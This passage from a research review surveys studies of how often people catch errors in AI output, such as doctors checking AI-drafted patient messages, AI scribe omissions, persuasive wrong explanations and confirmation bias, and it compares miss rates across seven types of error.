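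*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) compared sources of advice that were equally accurate but made different errors. The three tasks were predicting whether a speed dater wanted to meet the other person again, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and judging whether the person in a photo was over 21. First, 305 people each judged 50 cases from one task to establish which cases people usually got wrong.

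The researchers then created the "machine" advice by changing some of the correct answers. One version was wrong only on the cases that people found hardest, another only on those they found easiest, and a third on random cases. The advice was either as accurate as a majority vote of people (60–76%, depending on the task) or 84% accurate.

Another 596 people answered each case, saw the advice and answered again. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the machine had been right. On the other 25, they got no feedback, but earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

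When the machine's advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 43% of the time if the machine made human-like errors and 26% of the time if its errors were unlike a person's. They also considered the machine with human-like errors more useful, more predictable and about 6 percentage points more accurate, although both machines were equally accurate.

The study measured perceptions and advice-taking, and did not ask participants to look for errors. But each participant's final answer shows whether they overruled the machine, so the study's published averages and regression results allow a rough estimate of how often people rejected the machine's errors.

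| Machine's errors | People right before they saw the wrong advice | Share of these who gave in to it | People still right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 27% | 34% | 18% |
| Random | 66% | 21% | 52% |
| Alien | 91% | 12% | 80% |

The last column leaves out the few people who gave up a wrong answer even though the machine had given the same one. Including them would add at most about 5 percentage points to the 18%.

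People had to answer every case before seeing the advice, so they could hardly avoid inspecting it. The table therefore measures how well they recognised errors, and it strongly supports the view that human-like errors are harder to catch. The first column mostly reflects how the researchers built the advice, since they placed the human-like errors on cases that people get wrong. The second column is more informative because it covers only people whose first answer was right. These people accepted human-like errors almost three times as often as the other errors, perhaps because they trusted the machine that made them more, or because those errors came on difficult cases where they were unsure.

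The machine with alien errors still improved people's accuracy slightly more overall, because it was right on the cases where they most needed help. It could have helped much more, but people whose first answer was wrong accepted its correct advice only about 36% of the time, compared with 47% for the machine with human-like errors.

Unlike these participants, reviewers of written work read a fluent argument for the answer instead of a bare yes or no, and they rarely write down their own answer first.

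### Do failures at easy tasks put people off?

Automated systems often make errors no person would make, by failing at something anyone could do. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people look for targets with the help of an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials too, and their overall performance was worse.

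A second experiment found similar effects for false alarms, where the aid reported a target that wasn't there. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites this result as a reason to doubt that false alarms are inherently more noticeable than misses. Most studies that found false alarms more harmful used difficult detection tasks, in which people may not notice that the aid has missed something.

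The 2006 study, which measured trust and reliance, suggests that people readily notice a failure at an easy task, but that noticing one may lead them to reject help they need. Someone reviewing a model's work would then change correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Newer evidence from generative AI is less clear. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. A bid of 25 cents makes sense for someone who thinks the tool has at least an even chance of succeeding.

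People bid less when they had seen more failures, averaging 27 cents after one, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference, with average bids of 23 cents for simple diagrams and 25 for complex ones (p = 0.161). The researchers had designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so a smaller effect remains possible. Failures on simple diagrams did significantly lower people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them (p = 0.036). This fits two earlier studies, cited by Anthis and colleagues, in which people thought a system was less accurate if it had failed at easy tasks.

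Bids measure reliance, and the questions about expectations come closer to measuring trust. Nobody in the experiment had to find an error, but the explanation Anthis and colleagues offer is still relevant to review. They suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of failures as long as they can see what it is. A calculator can multiply faster than any person and can't hold a conversation, but people know what to expect from it and use it without hesitation. In the experiment, the pattern was easy to see because the failures were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones.

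If this explanation is right, errors no person would make are hardest to catch while they are unfamiliar. Once reviewers know the pattern, they are more likely to check the right places. Learning about a pattern of human-like errors helps in the same way, but reviewers also have to accept that one of their own beliefs is false.

Prior exposure to media about AI may matter too. Among people who had seen five failures, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less when the failures were on simple diagrams. People who did so more often did not, possibly because they already expected AI to fail at easy things.

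### Errors that look more typical than real ones

Model errors can also look more human than the errors people really make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write programs containing mistakes a student could plausibly make. Each program had to contain exactly one logical error and still compile, meaning that a computer could translate it into a form it can run.

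Two of the researchers then rated 205 faulty programs by real students and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5 for plausibility, the model's errors averaged 4.27 and the students' errors 3.78. The researchers also took 83.7% of the model's programs for student work, but this figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the corresponding percentage for the real students' programs.

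About two-thirds of the model's errors were faulty conditions or mistakes at the boundaries of a range, such as stopping a loop one step too early, compared with 37% of real students' errors. The students more often chose the wrong approach altogether or made several mistakes at once, so their programs were harder to match to a single familiar misconception.

The study doesn't show that models make human-like errors when asked for correct answers, because Keramati and colleagues told the models to imitate students. They cite earlier work in which a model without such guidance did not produce a realistic mix of bugs. The study also doesn't measure how well people detect errors, because both raters knew that every program contained one. Only one rater assessed each program, except in ambiguous cases, which the two discussed.

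A plausible error isn't always hard to catch. For example, a loop that stops one step too early is a typical human mistake, and many programmers routinely check for it. This supports part of Schneier and Sanders's argument, because people have developed good checks for some of their own errors. Those checks help with slips people already know about, but less with a false belief that the whole profession shares.

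### A comparison of corrected translations

Research on translation comes closer to testing directly whether people catch errors. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019), students corrected a Japanese machine translation of a 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. Yamada had run the same exercise in 2014 with an older version of Google Translate, which relied on statistics about words and phrases. The newer version used a neural network and generally produced more fluent text.

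| | Older system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the translation | 31 | 10 |
| Average number corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Correction rate | 77.7% | 68% |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the neural system's errors, although they reported about the same effort. Yamada suggests that its errors may have been harder to correct because they were more human-like. The final translations still had less than half as many major errors, because the neural system had made far fewer to begin with.

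The difference in correction rates is weak evidence, however. The two groups of students came from different years and partly from different universities. The neural translation also had only ten errors, so a single error could change its correction rate by up to 10 percentage points. If nobody had corrected one particular error, for example, the rate for the other nine would be 76%, almost the same as for the older system. The neural system may also have avoided the errors that are easiest to fix, leaving ones that are difficult for reasons other than how human-like they are.

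Correction is also a stricter measure than recognition, since a student may notice that a sentence is wrong without being able to translate it correctly. The results don't separate students who never compared a sentence with the original from those who compared it and saw no problem.

### After one absurd error

An absurd error can make a reviewer check the rest of the output more carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment. One had caught an AI system citing an article that did not exist, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. The researchers say it is unclear whether the renewed attention lasts beyond the immediate failure.

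Research on older kinds of automation suggests that failures strongly affect how people see and use a system. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system with the help of a fault-identifying aid, and varied how long they used the aid before it failed. Failures affected trust, complacency and uncritical reliance on the aid's advice more than correct recommendations did. *Learning From the Slips of Others* notes that errors on easy tasks stand out and that the first failure especially influences how people use a system afterwards. According to *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, people who expect a lot of an automated system lose more trust after it fails than they would after a human error.

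Greater scrutiny should help much more with alien errors than with human-like ones. Suppose the reviewer of the 50-page report finds the cabbages on page 2. He then inspects everything in the difficult passages and 70% of the alien errors elsewhere. He now catches 67% of the remaining alien errors instead of 19%. His catch rate for human-like errors rises only from 27% to 30%, because closer reading doesn't change what he believes.

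Absurd errors can be useful warnings, which reviewers may lose as models improve. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked a system's work at first, but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Suppose a model makes a few absurd errors and 10 less obvious ones, and a suspicious reviewer catches five of the 10. If the developer removes only the absurd errors and the reviewer relaxes, he might catch only three. Seven would then get through instead of five, even though the model makes fewer mistakes.

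The warning can also mislead. A reviewer who finds an absurd error may conclude that the whole document is unreliable, much as people seem to have distrusted the aid that missed easy targets. Or the reviewer may correct the error, feel the job is done and read the rest no more carefully than before. None of these studies measured how often people catch human-like errors in a document after finding one that no person would make.

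### How far is the question settled?

We can be fairly confident that people recognise fewer human-like errors than alien ones when they inspect both. This is partly true by definition, because people who make a mistake themselves will often accept it from someone else. It isn't entirely so, though, since people can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have worked out. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' results support the claim for simple yes-or-no judgements, and Yamada's are at least consistent with it.

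There is much less evidence about which errors people inspect. Schneier and Sanders may be right that reviewers of long documents look in the wrong places for errors no person would make, but their essay gives examples rather than measurements. The experiments on trust and reliance can't settle this, because a person who trusts a system less may reject more of its output without finding more of its errors. So nobody knows whether human-like errors get past reviewers more often than other errors in ordinary work.

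A direct test would start by finding out which mistakes people make on their own. Researchers could then match common mistakes with ones that almost nobody made, by importance and by how long each takes to check, and put both kinds into the same long documents. They would also need to record what reviewers read and look up. Dissanayake and colleagues already recorded where people looked and what they clicked, so the equipment exists. Researchers would have to place the errors where models make them, because spreading both kinds evenly through the document would remove the difference in location that Schneier and Sanders consider important.

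## Which errors does human review miss most often?

Doctors who checked AI-drafted messages to patients missed about two-thirds of the errors researchers had planted. They missed a misspelt drug name almost as often as a life-threatening illness in a child, although recognising the illness takes medical judgement and spotting the misspelling takes only careful reading.

Biro and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 messages with a draft reply to each, edited the replies and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained an error, as listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed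 urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 15 of the 20 doctors (75%) missed the ketoacidosis, and at least 13 (65%) missed each of the other three errors. The average doctor missed 66.6% of the four errors, so the miss rates for the drug name, the vaccination advice and the blood clot must all have been about 65%. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts.

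Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Since 65–75% missed each error, between 20% and 40% edited a faulty draft but left the mistake in. These doctors had evidently read at least part of the draft, so an employer can't assume that someone who edited a document also checked it.

Shared beliefs probably explain few of these misses. Some doctors may have learned the older vaccination guidance and never replaced it, but primary care doctors know the signs of a blood clot and can spell common drug names. The similar miss rates for the four errors suggest that most doctors who missed one didn't read closely enough or didn't stop to think. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 good drafts made the doctors less vigilant, and 90% of the doctors said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance. But 20 doctors are too few to show that the four errors were equally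 hard to catch, since the 95% confidence interval for a miss rate of 13 in 20 runs from about 43% to 82%.

### Do people catch more errors in human work?

All the drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment came with an AI label, so the results don't show whether the doctors would have done better with a colleague's drafts. Experiments on journal peer review from before language models existed give a rough baseline. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent a medical journal's reviewers papers with nine major errors each. In the first paper, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine on average and missed 71%. In an earlier experiment, *Who reviews the reviewers?* (Baxt and colleagues, 1998), 68% of reviewers did not realise that the paper's results didn't support its conclusions.

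The 71% and 66.6% figures can't be compared directly because a journal article and a message to a patient are too different. But experts evidently miss most planted errors in human work too, so a two-thirds miss rate is not by itself evidence that AI output is harder to check.

The experiment mentioned earlier directly tested the effect of authorship, using a suggested grade that came from either a colleague or an AI system. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list next to the exercise marked each of the pupil's five answers as correct or incorrect. The pupil had four correct answers in one version, for a fair grade of 8, and only one in the other, for a fair grade of 2.

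The table shows the average distance between the teachers' final grades and the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points away.

| Suggested grade | Label: colleague | Label: AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label made teachers less accurate when the grade was too harsh, but the difference was not statistically significant when it was too lenient. For harsh grades, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The 22% mentioned earlier comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics.

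Either way, the label mattered much less than the suggestion itself. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still corrected only about half of the mistake, although they could have worked out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. Some teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or a pupil's home life when grading. That could explain why they left a weak exercise's grade too high, but not why they left a good exercise's grade too low.

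Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let the harsh AI grade stand mainly because they saw the system as competent. This explanation is tentative, because the teachers answered questions about competence after choosing a grade, and on average they rated the AI system's ability below a colleague's. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are also uncertain. An employer might well choose such people to check a model's work.

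### Omissions

An omission is harder to notice than a wrong grade, because everything on the page may be correct. Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. One scribe left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The doctor can catch this only by remembering the conversation or checking the recording.

That example comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), in which 31 doctors in California rated AI-drafted notes from their own clinics. The doctors reported omissions in 64 of 356 notes (18%) and invented information in 41 (11.5%). They considered 7 of the omissions and 9 of the inventions serious.

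These figures count only the errors that the doctors noticed, usually a few hours after the visit, so they don't show what share of all errors the doctors caught. They also exclude details missing from the draft that the doctor would have left out too, because the survey question was whether the draft lacked anything the doctor would have included.

Such shared omissions could be common. In *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes and related tools, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information in direct comparisons. In one study of nurses, 50.5% of the problems patients discussed were missing from the written record. A reviewer used to incomplete notes may find a model's incomplete note normal.

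*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects the few measurements of how many omissions people catch:

- In a review study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions.
- Twelve radiologists tested by Shen and colleagues found 61.8% of missing words on average, in cases where the text itself gave the gap away. Individual radiologists ranged from 42% to 92%.
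- The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of the time.

People caught the most omissions when the text contained a clue, fewer when they had to compare it with a source, and fewest when they had to realise for themselves that something was missing. This order is plausible, but the participants, documents and omissions differed across the three cases, so the clue or source may not explain it.

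O'Kane and colleagues write that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because reviewers have to notice what is missing. Biro and colleagues' results don't support this, since the doctors in their experiment missed a typo nearly as often as they missed omissions. Of the three experiments, only this one lets us compare omissions with other errors in the same documents, but it contained only four errors.

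Omissions are also more frequent than inventions in most studies. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which scribes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript and invented 1.47% of the sentences in the note. Of the omissions, 16.7% were rated as able to cause major harm, compared with 44% of the inventions. Dangerous omissions therefore affected about 0.6% of transcript sentences, and dangerous inventions about 0.6% of note sentences. Since a transcript normally has more sentences than the note, there were probably more dangerous omissions than dangerous inventions. The doctors in California, however, reported slightly fewer serious omissions than serious inventions. They may have overlooked some omissions, although the two studies also used different systems and definitions.

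### Errors that review does remove

Review can also work very well. O'Kane and colleagues report that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced with speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. These are probably shares of notes, in which case reviewers removed all such errors from about 88% of the affected notes.

Speech recognition software only has to write down what someone said, so a reviewer who remembers the words or can replay the recording can check the note against them. Many of the errors also look strange. In another study that O'Kane and colleagues describe, a system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes, which an orthodontist would know was wrong without hearing the recording.

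The high error rate may have helped too. A reviewer who finds a serious mistake in most notes has good reason to keep reading carefully, while the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment saw mostly good drafts. The reviewer's job may also matter, since someone employed to correct transcripts has more time than a doctor between appointments.

Reviewers lose some of these advantages when a language model summarises a consultation. The summary rewords what people said and leaves much of it out by design, so the reviewer has to judge whether each choice was reasonable. A wrong sentence in a summary is also more likely to read smoothly than a misheard one in a transcript.

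### Explanations that make an error convincing

A model's errors can be harder to catch when the model argues for them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false, with different evidence for each of five groups. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations used as evidence after receiving the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and its verdict was correct on 78% of the claims.

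The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly and claims that it judged incorrectly. This split also works for the groups that didn't see GPT-3.5's verdicts, because all the claims came from the same set.

| What people saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
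| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation ended up with the wrong answer 65% of the time. People who saw only the claim were wrong in 51% of these cases, so the explanation seems to account for the other 14 percentage points. Over all claims, people with explanations were right 74% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every verdict.

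People who accepted a wrong verdict often explained that they knew nothing about the topic or that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia. Sometimes the quotation or the reasoning from it was wrong. Having the real passages next to the explanation helped only a little, from 35% to 43%, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, one claim stated that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. A reader can catch this without knowing anything about Hughes. But reviewers lose this clue if a model's arguments become more consistent, as the reading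 model's did after RLHF in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Seeing arguments for both sides made people better at rejecting wrong verdicts but worse at accepting right ones. In the table, their accuracy rises by 21 percentage points where the model is wrong and falls by 14 where it is right. At these rates, the method improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time, and few people would use such a model. GPT-3.5 is old, and a better model might argue more or less convincingly for a false answer.

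### Confirmation bias in research by reviewers

More time and a search engine can make reviewers more certain of a mistake, even though both should help those who don't know the answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that the answers were usually but not always right, and had about 20 minutes to research each question online.

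After doing their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second round in which they earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. In one question, two Lojban translations of a sentence differed by a single word, so confirming that the other words were right would not help someone choose between them.

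Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 about what to look up, but it didn't improve their results. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other freelancers and 75% for GPT-4.

Ten more people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points instead of 4–6. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers. People who mostly accept a model's answers will score about as well as the model, so seeing the answers first may have held back the best researchers and helped the weakest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

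In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. Each person answered four questions, including one the model had previously got wrong. On that question, 120 people (62.5%) missed the error and 72 answered correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had changed its answer and argued for the right option. Another 12 people had selected an answer by mistake, already knew the answer, consulted another source or learned nothing useful. Only the remaining 40 people (21% of the 192) found the error by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them.

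In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suspect that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy requires no skill at finding errors, but it helps only where people know things that the model doesn't.

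Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a person knows the answers to 5 of those. Together they can get 85 right. If a newer model learns those 5 answers, the person adds nothing, despite knowing as much as before. Reviewers at work have some knowledge that won't appear in training text, such as what a patient said this morning or what a client has already rejected. They should be most useful for catching errors about such things.

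People also tire of checking. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged chatbots' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-written answers, including some with plausible citations.

### Seven types of error

The table compares seven types of error that a reviewer may face. The middle columns are judgements based on how each type of error works. The last column gives the closest measurement, and a dash means none of the studies described so far measured the rate.

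| Error | Does the reviewer know better? | Does anything look wrong? | What would expose it? | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misconception | No | No | A source from outside the group that holds it | About 80%, for yes-or-no cases that people usually get wrong |
| Invalid step to a believable conclusion | Often, if he ignores the conclusion | Seldom | The same argument about another subject | 92%, for students judging one ready-made argument |
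| Fabricated source | Not without searching | Seldom | A search for the title and authors | – |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Not without reading it | No | Reading the source | 57%, for wrong verdicts with links to real passages |
| Omission | Often | Seldom | Comparison with the recording or source | 38–75% |
| Outdated consensus | Only if he has kept up | No | Current guidance | About 65%, for vaccination advice |
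| Obvious absurdity | Yes | Yes | Reading the sentence | – |

The first two rates are the highest, but both come from experiments that chose difficult cases: Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' test of advice and the 1983 test of belief bias. They show that nearly everyone can miss such errors, but not how often people miss them in ordinary documents.

The 57% comes from the group in Si and colleagues' study that saw both the passages and the explanation. Each explanation cited the Wikipedia passages it relied on, so a wrong verdict came with real sources that didn't support it. Reviewers who have to find and open the sources themselves will probably miss more.

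The published counts of fabricated sources that got through review leave out the ones reviewers caught, so the miss rate is unknown.

Nobody measured the rate for absurdities either, but the typo in the drug name suggests that even a visible mistake can get past most reviewers.

### Why the rates don't form a ranking

The studies define a miss differently. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, a doctor missed an error if it remained in the sent message, even if the doctor had noticed it and thought it harmless. In Si and colleagues' experiment, a miss was a wrong choice between true and false. Someone who guessed would be right half the time in that experiment, whereas a doctor wouldn't correct a drug name by guessing. The miss rate was about 65% in both experiments, but that doesn't mean the errors were equally hard to catch.

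Other studies don't measure how often reviewers catch individual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* mentions a test in which two doctors scored 81% and 69% at telling whether a medical text contained an error. A doctor can score points on this test by flagging the wrong sentence in a text with an error, or by approving a text without one. Goulas and colleagues measured how far a grade was from the fair one. That distance can't be converted into a catch rate without knowing how many teachers moved the grade fully to the fair one.

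A catch rate also depends on how many errors someone else finds in the same documents. *One note in three* (2026) used AI reviewers to help examine notes from three AI scribes. Changing only the reviewers' instructions raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit, but 54–86% in other audits.

A reviewer's measured catch rate depends on what the auditor counts as an error. Suppose a doctor corrects 30 errors in a batch of notes. If an auditor counts only dangerous mistakes and finds 40 in the original drafts, including those 30, the catch rate is 75%. If another auditor counts every imprecise phrase and finds 150, the catch rate for the same corrections is 20%.

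In the experiments by Biro, Si and Recchia and their colleagues, about one in four or five of the drafts, verdicts or answers was wrong. Many current systems make far fewer mistakes on routine work. If reviewers become less vigilant when a system is usually right, as Biro and colleagues suspect, they may catch a smaller share of errors at work than they did in these experiments. But a doctor responsible for a real patient may read more carefully than one in a simulation.

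A fair ranking would require the same people to review every type of error in the same documents. Researchers would also need about 330 independent reviews of each error, compared with 20 in Biro and colleagues' experiment, to reliably tell a miss rate of 65% from one of 75%.

The errors that reviewers miss at the highest rate may not be the ones that reach readers most often. Suppose a set of reports contains 40 omissions, of which reviewers miss half, and 2 fabricated sources, of which they miss 95%. The final versions will contain 20 omissions and about 2 fabricated sources. An employer who ranked errors by miss rate would spend money on checking references first, even though about ten times as many omissions remain. That might still be the right choice if a single fabricated source could lead to a court sanction and most of the omissions were trivial.
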